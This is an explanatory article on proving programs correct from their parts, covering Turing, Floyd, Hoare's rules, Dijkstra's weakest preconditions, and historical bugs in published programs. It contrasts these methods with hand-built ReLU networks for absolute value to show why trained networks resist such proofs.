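# Proving a program correct from what its parts do, and why trained neural networks resist the method

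## Programs, specifications and trained networks

A computer program is correct when it does what a description of its task requires, on every input the description covers. Programmers usually argue that a program is correct by working out what each line and function does, then combining those facts into a claim about the whole. Since a lecture by Alan Turing in 1949, computer scientists have developed this habit into a branch of mathematical proof. A neural network is also a program, in that a computer runs it to turn inputs into outputs, but its behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no programmer wrote. An automatic procedure adjusted those numbers until the network's answers fitted a collection of examples. This makes it much harder to justify a claim about the whole network from what its parts do.

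### Saying what a program should do

A running program stores values in named variables. The values of all its variables at one moment make up its state, and each instruction either changes the state or decides which instruction comes next. A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result, so that other code can use it without repeating its contents. The absolute value of a number is its size without its sign: 20 for 20, and also 20 for −20. Most programmers would compute it with an if-statement:

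```
function abs(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    else:
        return x
```

Whether this function is correct depends on what it is meant to do. A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough that someone can check the program's output against it. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare proposed stating a program's purpose as assertions about the values of its variables. The precondition describes what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition describes what then holds after it. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, give the modern notation as {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true when the program S starts, Q is true when S finishes. A program that never finishes cannot violate such a specification, so showing that a program stops requires a separate proof.

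The absolute value needs no precondition beyond x being a number, but its postcondition takes more care. The makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, use this function to teach beginners how a specification can be true and still useless. If the postcondition is only that the result y is at least zero, the if-statement above meets it, but so does a function that always returns 0. Adding the requirement that y equals either x or −x fixes the specification, because only one value of y then satisfies it for each x.

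A program is correct only relative to a specification, and the same code can meet one specification and fail another. For example, a computer cannot write out the square root of 2 in full, so a specification for a square root function has to allow some error. In *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, Yang and Rinard give a precondition that x is at least zero and a postcondition that the result is not negative and its square lies between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x, where ε is a small tolerance. For the input 2, a result of 1.414 meets this specification if ε is one part in a thousand, but not if ε is one part in ten thousand.

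The precondition and postcondition of a function together form its contract. The caller, meaning the code that uses the function, must make the precondition true and may then rely on the postcondition, whatever code is inside the function. Course notes from the University of Maryland give the example of a function that triples its input. A caller passes in 18, and the goal is to prove that the result is below 100. The function's code shows that the result is 54, but the proof fails because the contract does not mention this. The contract also lets a programmer rewrite the inside of the function without disturbing any caller. Hoare drew the same consequence for proofs, that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness.

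### Testing and verification

Hoare also wrote that programmers of his day tried a program on particular cases, fixed it when the results were wrong, and came to believe it would always work after it had succeeded on a reasonable variety of cases. This is testing, which checks chosen inputs, whereas verification shows that a property holds for all inputs in a stated set.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, explained why the difference matters using a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. All 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications could in principle be tested, but at some tens of microseconds each, this would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a feasible sample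 might miss whole classes of difficult cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

That is a little too strong, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a function accepts only a small, finite set of inputs, running it on all of them is a proof. A function on calendar dates may accept infinitely many inputs, but a few million runs can establish that it works for every date within 10,000 years of today. Verification differs from testing in that it covers the whole stated set of inputs. It matters little whether this is done by reasoning or by brute force, though brute force is infeasible for most programs.

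Dijkstra's solution was to consider the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box, a device known only by its inputs and outputs. In *Structured programming* he put this more sharply, saying that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. A person or a machine must therefore be able to work out from the text what the program does.

### Neural networks and their weights

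A neural network consists of many copies of one simple calculation. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, as it often does. A common non-linear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a network that does this calculation once, ReLU(2x + 1). For x = 3, the sum is 7 and the output is 7. For x = −3, the sum is −5 and the output is 0.

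Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs, and the last layer usually returns a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. Such a network has no loops, so it always finishes, and the number of steps it takes is known before it runs.

Training sets the weights using a sample of inputs paired with the right outputs and a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the right one. The aim is to make the average loss over the sample small. For example, a tiny network might compute w · ReLU(−x), with a single adjustable weight w that starts at 0.5. Suppose the sample has one example, with input −4 and right output 4. The network returns 2, so if the loss is the square of the error, it is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. Training moves w a small step against the slope, say by 0.01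 × 16, to 0.66. The network now returns 2.64, and the loss has fallen to about 1.85. Many more steps bring w close to 1. Training a large network applies the same operation to an enormous number of weights at once, using a method called backpropagation to compute all the slopes efficiently.

The code that trains and runs a network can be very short. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fitted the training and running of a GPT, the type of network behind many chatbots, into one Python file that uses no specialised libraries. The file is about 200 lines long by the count in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026). Its opening comment describes it as "the complete algorithm" and everything else as efficiency. A programmer can justify those lines one by one in the ordinary way. The code around a commercial model is much longer, but somebody who understood all of it would still not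 know how the model will answer a particular question, because the code only specifies how to multiply and add the weights, and the answer depends on their values. Karpathy wrote in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0* that a programmer writes classical software as explicit instructions, line by line, while in a network the program is the weights, which are too numerous for a person to write.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can print its weights. Petersen and Zech note that such models are often still black boxes, because the effect of any weight depends on how it interacts with the many sums and non-linear steps around it. Dijkstra's multiplier, by contrast, was a black box because its user had not looked inside, and the user could understand it by doing so.

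### The absolute value as a network

Computing an absolute value doesn't require a neural network, but it is a useful example because it has an exact specification. Albarghouthi observes that no one can mathematically define the right answer for the tasks people actually train networks on, such as recognising cats. The two networks below were built by hand for illustration rather than trained.

Network A computes

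A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Network B computes

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10.

Each network has one layer of two neurons, followed by a weighted sum. Network A is easy to follow. If x is positive, its first neuron returns x and its second returns 0. If x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. If x is zero, both return 0. In every case, the sum is the absolute value of x.

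Network B combines two standard devices. Yarotsky (2018) uses both in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*. The first is the identity |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. It requires the network to carry x itself to the final sum, but a neuron with a ReLU would turn a negative x into zero. The second device avoids this by adding a number to x that is large enough to keep the result from going negative, applying the ReLU, and then subtracting the same number. With the number 10, this gives ReLU(x + 10) − 10, which equals x as long as x is at least −10. A large enough number always exists for Yarotsky's networks because their inputs come from a bounded range, but Network B's inputs are not restricted in this way.

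A and B agree for every x ≥ −10 but differ when x is below −10. For x of zero or more, B returns 2x − (x + 10) + 10, which is x. For x between −10 and 0, the first neuron returns 0, so B returns −(x + 10) + 10, which is −x. Below −10, both neurons return 0, so B always returns the constant 10.

| x | if-statement | network A | network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
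| −11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| −20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Network B does not meet the full specification, because it returns 10 for an input of −20, when the correct output is 20. If the precondition x ≥ −10 is added, the same network is correct. It also meets the weak postcondition from the Dafny lesson for every input, because it never returns a negative number. A programmer could safely replace the if-statement with network A anywhere, but with network B only where every caller passes inputs of −10 or more.

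A tester who tried a million inputs between −10 and 1,000 would find no fault in B. Both networks also have a loss of exactly zero on any sample of correct examples from that range, so the loss alone gives no basis for selecting A over B during training.

Inspecting the weights does not settle the matter. Petersen and Zech point out that different weights can typically produce the same function. In network A, for instance, replacing ReLU(x) with half of ReLU(2x) would change no output. The case analysis exposes B, and it takes a few lines for two neurons and one input.

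### Arguing from the parts

Turing described the method as early as 1949, in a lecture. He proposed that the programmer make definite assertions that a checker can examine one at a time, and "from which the correctness of the whole programme easily follows" (quoted by Apt and Olderog). His example was a program for computing factorials, the products 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a given number. Albarghouthi describes the proof as breaking the program into single instructions, proving a small claim about each, and combining the claims. Later proof rules made this last step exact.

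The argument for network A is short. One neuron returns the positive part of x, the other returns the size of the negative part, at least one of the two is always zero, and the final step adds them to give |x|. The corresponding argument for network B would be that one neuron, doubled, supplies twice the positive part of x, the other, less 10, supplies a copy of x, and the final step subtracts the copy. Subtracting x from twice its positive part does give |x|, but the second neuron, less 10, supplies a copy of x only when x ≥ −10. At x = −20 it supplies −10. Checking the parts one at a time identifies both the faulty part and the precondition under which it would be sound.

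This only works if the claims about the parts are very reliable, and larger programs need more reliable claims. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each correct with probability 0.999, would have only about a 37% chance of being correct.

The argument has the same form for small and large programs: each part does its job and the parts fit together in a known way, so the whole program does what its makers intended.

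## Proving a program statement by statement, 1949 to 1976

### Turing's column totals

Turing gave his lecture, "Checking a Large Routine", on 24 June 1949 at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the text, which starts with a long addition:

1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768 = 26104

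Someone checking this sum has to do it all at one sitting, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. But if the person who did the sum also wrote down the separate column totals (23, 29, 17 and 34), the checker can confirm each total without looking at the others, then confirm the result with one small addition, 3974 + 22130.

Turing wanted programmers to write down the equivalent of column totals for their routines. The routine in the lecture computes the factorial n! using only addition. To get from 3! to 4!, it adds four copies of 6. A variable r records which factorial the routine has reached, s counts the copies, u holds the running total and v holds the number to add. Turing drew a flow diagram, labelled some of its points with letters, and tabulated what each storage location should contain whenever the machine reached one of those points. At point B, u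 should contain r!. The next box in the diagram copies u into v, so at the following point, C, v should also contain r!. Once the checker confirms that the table has this entry, column B is done. The checker can take the columns in any order, and finishes by comparing the start and stop columns with the programmer's claim about the whole routine.

A routine could pass all these checks and still run forever, so Turing also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. For the factorial routine he suggested

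2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k

where k is a small number attached to the current point in the diagram. This works like a countdown in hours, minutes and seconds, in which the minutes may jump from 0 back to 59, but only when the hours drop by one. Likewise r − s may go up when the routine moves on to the next factorial, but n − r then drops by one, and the factor 2⁸⁰ makes the drop outweigh the rise.

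Turing's proof had gaps. He mentioned that n! had to be less than 2⁴⁰ and then ignored the condition. F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones, who published a corrected text in 1984, noticed that the routine seems to compute 0! correctly although the assertions do not cover that case. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* covers it in a version for Why3, a modern verification tool. In that version, the precondition is n ≥ 0, r starts at 0, and the outer loop has the assertion u = r! and the decreasing quantity n − r.

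### Floyd's flowcharts

Turing's table mostly listed the contents of storage locations, and his lecture gave no general account of what a checker must verify for each kind of instruction. Robert Floyd gave one in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), crediting the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. Each box then has a verification condition, which requires that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true when the computer enters the box, the proposition on the outgoing arrow is true when it leaves.

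The if-statement for the absolute value makes a small example. Call its result y, and put these propositions on the arrows:

| Arrow | Proposition |
|---|---|
| into the test "x < 0?" | none needed |
| out of the test, answer yes | x < 0 |
| out of the test, answer no | x ≥ 0 |
| after y := −x | x < 0 and y = −x |
| after y := x | x ≥ 0 and y = x |
| exit, where the branches join | y ≥ 0, and y = x or y = −x |

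The symbol := assigns the value of the expression on the right to the variable on the left. Only the exit takes any thought to check. Execution can reach it from either branch, so the final proposition of each branch must imply the one at the exit, and both do.

These separate checks prove the claim about the whole program by induction on the number of steps. The proposition on the entrance is true at the start, and if the proposition before a box is true, the one on the arrow the computer takes out of the box is true too. The proposition on any arrow is therefore true whenever the computer reaches it. In particular, if the computer reaches the exit, the exit proposition is true.

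Floyd noticed that a machine could do much of this. From the proposition before a box, it can calculate the strongest proposition that must hold after the box, and so label most of the arrows with propositions itself. A loop blocks the calculation because the propositions at its top and bottom depend on each other. The programmer therefore has to supply propositions for the entrances and for one arrow in each innermost loop. Floyd thought mechanical theorem proving might then complete the verification.

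Floyd generalised Turing's use of a decreasing quantity to prove termination. The quantity can take values from any well-ordered set, an ordered set in which no sequence decreases forever. Examples include the non-negative integers and pairs of them in dictionary order. If every box in the flowchart lowers the value, the program must stop. Floyd described this as proving "a global property of a flowchart, by local arguments".

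### Hoare's rules

Hoare applied Floyd's treatment to program text instead of flowcharts. Program text nests statements inside loops and other statements, and the proof can follow that structure. Hoare gave one rule for each way of building a program, along with a rule that connects programs to ordinary logic. Below, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

The rule for assignment is

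{P[x := t]} x := t {P}

where P[x := t] is the assertion P with t written in place of x. To find out what must hold before x := x + 1 so that 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 holds after it, write x + 1 for x, which gives 1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10, or 0 ≤ x ≤ 9 for whole numbers. The rule is sound because x ends up with the value that t had beforehand, so anything true of t's value before the assignment is true of x after it.

Hoare's rule works from the result back to the start. The obvious forward rule, that x = t holds after x := t, fails for x := x + 1, since no number equals itself plus one. Floyd's forward rule avoids this by introducing a name for the old value of x, which Hoare's rule doesn't need.

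For two statements in sequence, the rule of composition is

from {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, infer {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

S₂ starts in exactly the state in which S₁ finished. R is true of that state, which is all that S₂ requires.

The rule of consequence is

from P → P₁, {P₁} S {Q₁} and Q₁ → Q, infer {P} S {Q}.

The rule of consequence allows a proof to use a stronger starting condition than the program needs and a weaker final condition than the program guarantees. Since x := x + 1 takes any x from 0 to 9 to a value from 1 to 10, it also takes x = 3 to a value of at least 1.

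Hoare's 1969 paper has no rule for if-statements. The usual rule requires a proof of each branch, with the result of the test as an extra assumption. These two proofs correspond to the two branches of the flowchart above. Apt and Olderog give this rule alongside a related one from 1971.

The rule for loops is

from {P ∧ B} S {P}, infer {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}.

The assertion P is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. The rule is sound because P is true at the start, and each pass begins with P and B both true and ends with P true. Reasoning about a single pass is therefore enough to show that P is true after any number of passes, including none. The loop can only end when the test B fails, so P and ¬B are both true when it ends.

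Leroy illustrates the rule with a loop that starts from x = 0 and repeats x := x + 1 while x < 10. When the loop ends, the test has failed, so x ≥ 10, and the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 then gives x = 10. The assertion x ≥ 0 is also an invariant, but it is too weak to prove this, because it leaves open that x is greater than 10. The assertion x ≤ 9 is too strong to be an invariant, because the last pass makes it false.

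### The division program

Hoare's worked example uses repeated subtraction to find the quotient q and remainder r when x is divided by y. All variables are non-negative integers.

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := 1 + q
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, the values each time the computer reaches the loop test are:

| Passes completed | r | q | r + y·q | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
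| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 | no |

The program stops with quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2. Both change on every pass, but r + y·q always equals 17, the value of x, which suggests the invariant x = r + y·q. Here r is the part of x still to be divided, and q counts how many times the program has subtracted y.

The proof must first show that the two opening assignments make the invariant true. By the assignment rule, x = r + y·q holds after q := 0 if x = r + y·0 holds before it. Similarly, x = r + y·0 holds after r := x if x = x + y·0 holds before it. This last equation is true for any x and y, so the opening assignments need no precondition.

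The next task is to show that one pass preserves the invariant. Again, start from the end. For x = r + y·q to hold after q := 1 + q, the assertion x = r + y·(1 + q) must hold before it. For that to hold after r := r − y, the program must begin the pass with

x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (r − y) + y + y·q, which equals r + y·q, so the invariant guarantees the condition required for the pass. Cancelling y also depends on the loop test, because with non-negative integers (r − y) + y = r only when y ≤ r.

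The invariant is usually false in the middle of a pass. After the first subtraction in the example, r is 12 and q is still 0, so r + y·q is 12. The assertion x = r + y·(1 + q) holds at this point, since 12 + 5 = 17. The loop rule allows this because it only requires the invariant to hold between passes.

The loop rule now gives x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) at the end, and composition joins the loop to the opening lines. With DIV standing for the whole program, the result is the triple

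{true} DIV {x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r)}

The precondition "true" places no restriction on the program's starting state. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines, two of which are facts of arithmetic. Each of the others applies a rule, and a clerk could check it by comparing symbols. Hoare called such proofs "excessively tedious" and expected that extra rules would eventually allow an informal sketch to replace them. Such a sketch is closer to how people reason when they read code.

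Hoare also described this postcondition as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. One reason is that it refers only to final values. A program that set x := 0, y := 1, q := 0 and r := 0 regardless of its inputs would satisfy it. Apt and Olderog describe the usual fix: introducing names x₀ and y₀ for the original values and requiring x = x₀ and y = y₀ both before and after the program runs.

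### Partial and total correctness

The division proof has no condition on y, so it also applies when y = 0. With x = 17 and y = 0, each pass subtracts nothing from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant 17 = 17 + 0·q and the loop test 0 ≤ 17 both stay true, so the program never stops. The postcondition includes ¬(0 ≤ r), which is false for every non-negative r. The triple is still true because it only concerns runs that finish, and here there are none. *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs* (Cousot, 1990) gives the extreme case of a loop whose test is always true and whose body does nothing, for which any postcondition is provable.

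Computer scientists call this kind of claim partial correctness. Total correctness adds that the program finishes from every start that satisfies the precondition. Hoare acknowledged that his 1969 rules give only partial correctness. He accepted that the absence of infinite loops needs a proof, but thought that for failures such as running out of storage it was probably better to rely on a warning from the computer.

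Floyd's paper two years earlier had already dealt with the division example properly. Its flowchart has y > 0 in the precondition and a decreasing pair of numbers on the arrows, the first of which is x − q. A rule in Hoare's style, which Apt and Olderog trace to Susan Owicki and David Gries in 1976, adds two requirements to the loop rule. The programmer must name an integer expression t, then show that every pass lowers it and that the invariant implies t ≥ 0. Because an integer cannot keep decreasing without becoming negative, the loop must end.

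For division, t can be r, and the invariant becomes r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1. In the example, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2. If y were 0, the proof would fail at this step, because r − 0 is not less than r.

### Procedures and recursion

A procedure is like a function, but may also change its caller's variables. Hoare suggested using the proof of a procedure's contract as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, so that a large proof would have the same structure as its program. Suppose a programmer packages the division program as divide(q, r : x, y), with precondition y > 0 and postcondition x = r + y·q ∧ r < y. In this notation, which Hoare also used, the procedure may change the variables before the colon but only read the values after it. A caller who writes divide(weeks, days : 100, 7) can conclude from the contract alone that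 100 = days + 7·weeks and days < 7, which gives 14 weeks and 2 days.

Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, splits this reasoning into two rules. The first is used once, to prove a procedure's contract from its body. The second is used at each call, to substitute the caller's variables and values into the contract. Cook considered a simpler rule that would substitute them into the body, but rejected it because every call with different arguments would need a new proof.

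Substituting the caller's variables for a procedure's parameters can produce a false postcondition. For example, a procedure that sets a to b + 1 has the postcondition a = b + 1. If a caller passes the same variable x for both, the postcondition becomes x = x + 1, which is never true, even though the call runs normally. Cook's rules forbid such calls. According to Cook, published rules for procedures usually had technical bugs, and he found some in earlier versions of his own paper while trying to prove the rules sound. Pointers make the problem much worse because they let a program reach one storage location under several names. Separation logic later handled many such cases.

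Some procedures call themselves, which is known as recursion:

```
function fact(n):
    if n = 0: return 1
    else: return n × fact(n − 1)
```

Under its contract, fact takes an integer n of at least 0 and returns n!. Because the body calls fact, proving the contract seems to require already knowing what fact does. Hoare's rule of 1971 permits "the use of the desired conclusion as a hypothesis", so one can assume the contract for the inner call while proving the body. If n = 0, the function returns 1, which is 0!. Otherwise n − 1 is at least 0, so the inner call meets the precondition and by assumption returns (n − 1)!. Multiplying by n gives n!.

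This is not circular, for much the same reason that the loop rule is not. A call that finishes contains only a finite number of nested calls. The innermost call makes no further calls, so its correctness does not depend on the assumption. The call around it relies only on the innermost one, and so on outwards. A procedure that only called itself would satisfy any contract in the partial sense, since no call would ever finish. To prove total correctness, one may assume the contract only for calls with a smaller value of some non-negative quantity. For the procedure fact, that quantity is n.

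Michael Foley and Hoare used these rules in 1971 on Quicksort, a sorting procedure that divides an array in two and calls itself on the pieces. They proved that the final array is in order and is a rearrangement of the original. The second condition is needed because a procedure that overwrote the whole array with zeros would also leave it in order.

### Calculating backwards from the result

In the division proof, most of the assertions came from working backwards. Dijkstra (1975) turned this into a general method in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. For a program S and a desired result R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient, and did not ensure that the program would finish.

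For assignments, the calculation is Hoare's substitution. For two statements in sequence, wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)), which means calculating what S₂ needs and then what S₁ needs to provide it. Dijkstra used the method to derive a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The desired result is

(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y.

One way to make m equal to x or y is m := x. To find when this works, write x for m:

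(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y.

The first two parts are always true, which leaves x ≥ y. The assignment m := x therefore gives the right result exactly when x ≥ y. The same calculation for m := y gives y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions is always true, so the finished program uses them as its tests and makes an assignment whose condition holds.

For loops, Dijkstra defined a series of conditions H₀, H₁, H₂, …, where Hₖ guarantees that the loop finishes with the desired result after at most k passes. The weakest precondition is that at least one of these conditions is true. If we only want the division loop to finish, it does so without a pass if r < y, within one pass if r < 2y, and within k passes if r < (k + 1)·y. With y = 5 and r = 17, the last condition first holds at k = 3, which matches the trace. Some k satisfies it whenever y > 0, but none does when y = 0, so the calculation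 recovers the missing precondition, y > 0.

This worked because the pattern in the series was easy to spot. In general the series is infinite and has no convenient summary, so people still prove loops with an invariant and a decreasing quantity. Dijkstra found branching programs fairly straightforward to design by calculation, but said a loop requires "the invention" of both. He preferred to choose them first and write the loop body to suit them, so that the program and its proof would develop together.

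### What the rules can and cannot establish

Hoare's rules are sound, meaning they never prove a false triple as long as the facts of arithmetic and logic used in the proof are true. Hoare and Peter Lauer proved this in 1974 for simple programs with loops, and Cook proved it for a language with non-recursive procedures.

Completeness would be the converse, that every true triple has a proof. The rules alone can't prove even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment rule reduces this triple to 0 ≠ 1, a fact about numbers that no rule about programs can prove. Adding a proof system for arithmetic helps only partly, since results in mathematical logic from the 1930s imply that no such system can prove every truth about whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

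Cook separated the two difficulties. He assumed that a proof may use any true assertion without proving it, and that the language of assertions can describe the set of states a program can reach from any given precondition. Under these assumptions, he proved that every true partial-correctness triple in his programming language has a proof. This property, called relative completeness, means that the rules about programs are sufficient and that any remaining obstacle lies in the mathematics of the assertions. The result does not extend to every programming language. For example, some languages that combine recursion with the ability to pass procedures as arguments have no sound and relatively complete set of rules.

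Relative completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but gives no general way of finding it. The obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that reads the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. People often credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that neither the modern problem nor this common proof is, strictly speaking, in that paper.

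The triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never finishes, because no state satisfies "false". An algorithm that could decide every triple would therefore solve the halting problem. A proof system would also solve it if it could prove every true triple and its proofs could be checked mechanically. One could run S while searching for a proof that it never finishes, and eventually either S would finish or the search would find a proof.

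Even a very simple loop may have no computable invariant that proves it correct. In *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* (2001), Blass and Gurevich constructed a program with one loop and three variables that start at zero, whose only arithmetic is adding one, doubling and halving. The program never stops, and the set of states that the loop actually reaches is an invariant that can prove this. But they showed that, for every invariant that can prove it, no algorithm can tell in all cases whether a given state satisfies the invariant.

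These results rule out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct. A programmer who writes an ordinary loop usually has some reason to expect it to work. The invariant in the division program states what its programmer already knew about the purpose of r and q.

### The premises of the method

The rules depend on the language having a defined meaning. The assignment rule, for instance, works only if evaluating an expression doesn't change any variables. If evaluating f() also added 1 to y, the rule would still prove {y = 0} x := f() {y = 0}, because the assertion doesn't mention x, but the triple would be false. Hoare therefore excluded such side effects.

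A language must also define its arithmetic. On a toy machine that can store only the numbers 0 to 3, the sum 2 + 3 may stop the program, give 3 as the largest available number, or wrap around to 1. The nine laws of arithmetic that Hoare listed for the division proof hold in all three cases, but a proof that relied on x + 1 always being greater than x would fail in each. Hoare proposed that the laws and rules should define the language, and that every implementation should be required to satisfy them. If the compiler and hardware were also proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the result.

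The method also needs someone to state what each part is meant to do. A checker can confirm that x = r + y·q still holds after a pass through the loop, but someone has to propose it first. Turing expected the programmer to provide the table of assertions, and Floyd expected the programmer to provide the propositions for the loops. Backward calculation supplies many of the assertions in between, but the overall specification, the procedure contracts and the loop invariants usually have to come from people who know what the parts are for.

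Finally, there must be a sound rule for each way of joining parts. Composition works because one statement finishes before the next begins. Cousot shows how this fails when two parts run at the same time and share a variable X. Suppose the contract of one part, C, is that X has the same value at the end as at the start, while the other part performs X := 1. If C does nothing, X ends up as 1. But C could also satisfy its contract by copying X, changing it for a while and then restoring the copy. If X starts at 5 and the other part sets it to 1 just before C restores it, X ends up as 5. The contract describes only the start and end of C, so it doesn't determine the final value of X.

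In 1976, Owicki and Gries published a rule for proving programs whose parts run concurrently. It requires a separate proof of each part, plus a check that no statement in one part can falsify an assertion used in the other part's proof. For two parts with ten assignments and ten assertions each, this can mean 200 extra checks. These checks require examining the code inside both parts, which contracts normally allow a programmer to ignore.

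## Programmers who read code function by function, 1969 to the present

Few programmers write out a proof in Hoare's style, and most settle for an argument in ordinary language. In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program with an argument of this kind. Others were still discussing the program's faults in the 1980s.

### Naur's text formatter

Naur's program splits a text into lines. It may break a line only at a blank or newline character. No line may have more than a fixed number of characters, called MAXPOS, and each line must hold as much as possible. With MAXPOS set to 10, the text "the cat sat" should become the lines "the cat" and "sat", because all three words on one line would take 11 characters.

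The program collects the letters of each word in a buffer, a temporary store. When it reaches a blank or newline, it outputs the word with a blank or line break in front of it. This works in the middle of a text but can go wrong at either end. If the text ends right after "sat", the program never outputs that word. It can also output an unwanted blank or line break before the first word. Gerhart (1976) described both faults in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, in an appendix written with Lawrence Yelowitz. The appendix collects errors from published programs, many of which were teaching examples for the new methods of programming.

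Naur's argument relied on the assertion that the character before the word in the buffer was a blank or newline that the program had not yet output. This is true of every word after the first, but it is true of the first only if the text starts with a blank or newline, which the problem statement did not require. A check by Hoare's loop rule would therefore have failed at the start.

Ralph London later corrected one of the errors and proved several properties of the new version, including that it correctly places each word it outputs. He did not prove that the program outputs every word, and it could still omit the last one. Gerhart and Yelowitz called this a well-known pitfall in programs of this type.

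Another of Gerhart and Yelowitz's examples is a program for finding prime numbers, which repeatedly takes the smallest number left in a set, records it as prime and removes its multiples. The set starts with the numbers from 2 upwards, stored as a row of bits with the number 2 in position 0. One routine should have returned the smallest number but returned its position instead. On the first pass it returned 0, so the routine for removing multiples moved along the row in steps of 0 and never finished. The published proof had not checked that the stored bits matched the numbers in the algorithm. Gerhart and Yelowitz had heard that the program contained an error, and they found it quickly by working through the first pass by hand.

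Gerhart and Yelowitz concluded that most of the errors in their collection were shallow. The programmers had put their effort into the difficult parts and had not properly checked the parts that looked obvious. Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended testing programs as well as proving them, and having someone independent check the result.

Naur's problem statement was also at fault. According to Bertrand Meyer's *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018), John Goodenough and Gerhart, who examined the program in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), thought the statement was largely to blame. For example, Naur did not say what should happen to a word longer than MAXPOS, for which no output can satisfy the rules. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a replacement four times as long, but Meyer found fault with that too. He translated the problem into mathematics and then back into English.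 In his version, the output has a single blank or newline wherever the input has one or more, any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters include a newline, and the number of newlines is as small as possible.

Even this version differs from Naur's. Suppose MAXPOS is 5 and the text is "aa bb c". Naur's rule that each line must hold as much as possible gives "aa bb" and then "c". Meyer's version also allows "aa" and then "bb c", which uses the same number of newlines. Someone checking a program against one version could report a fault that does not exist under the other.

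### Stepwise abstraction

In the 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM developed a more systematic way of reading code, called stepwise abstraction. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes how the reader finds the smallest subprograms and works out the function that each one computes. A function here is a mathematical rule that takes the values of the variables before the code runs to their values afterwards. The reader then composes these functions into larger ones until a single function describes the whole program, and compares it with the specification.

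One of the programs in Basili and Selby's experiment contains a routine for reversing a list. In the notation used for the division program, it is:

```
n := length; i := 1;
while i ≤ n do
    pool[i] := pool[n];
    n := n − 1;
    i := i + 1
```

The elements of the list are in pool[1], pool[2] and so on. The smallest subprogram is the body of the loop, which has three assignments. Its function is to copy the element at position n into position i, then move i one place to the right and n one place to the left.

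The next part, the loop, starts with i at the left end of the list and n at the right end, and moves them towards each other until they cross. At each step, the loop has only changed positions to the left of i, so every element it copies still has its original value. The function of the loop is therefore to replace the left half of the list with a mirror image of the right half, leaving the right half and any middle element unchanged.

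The opening line only sets i and n, so this is also what the routine does to the list. The specification requires the same elements in reverse order, so 1, 2, 3, 4 should become 4, 3, 2, 1, but the function just derived gives 4, 3, 3, 4. The fault is in the first line of the loop body, which overwrites an element without saving it. If the body saved pool[i] beforehand and stored it in pool[n] after the copy, it would swap the two elements, and the loop would reverse the list.

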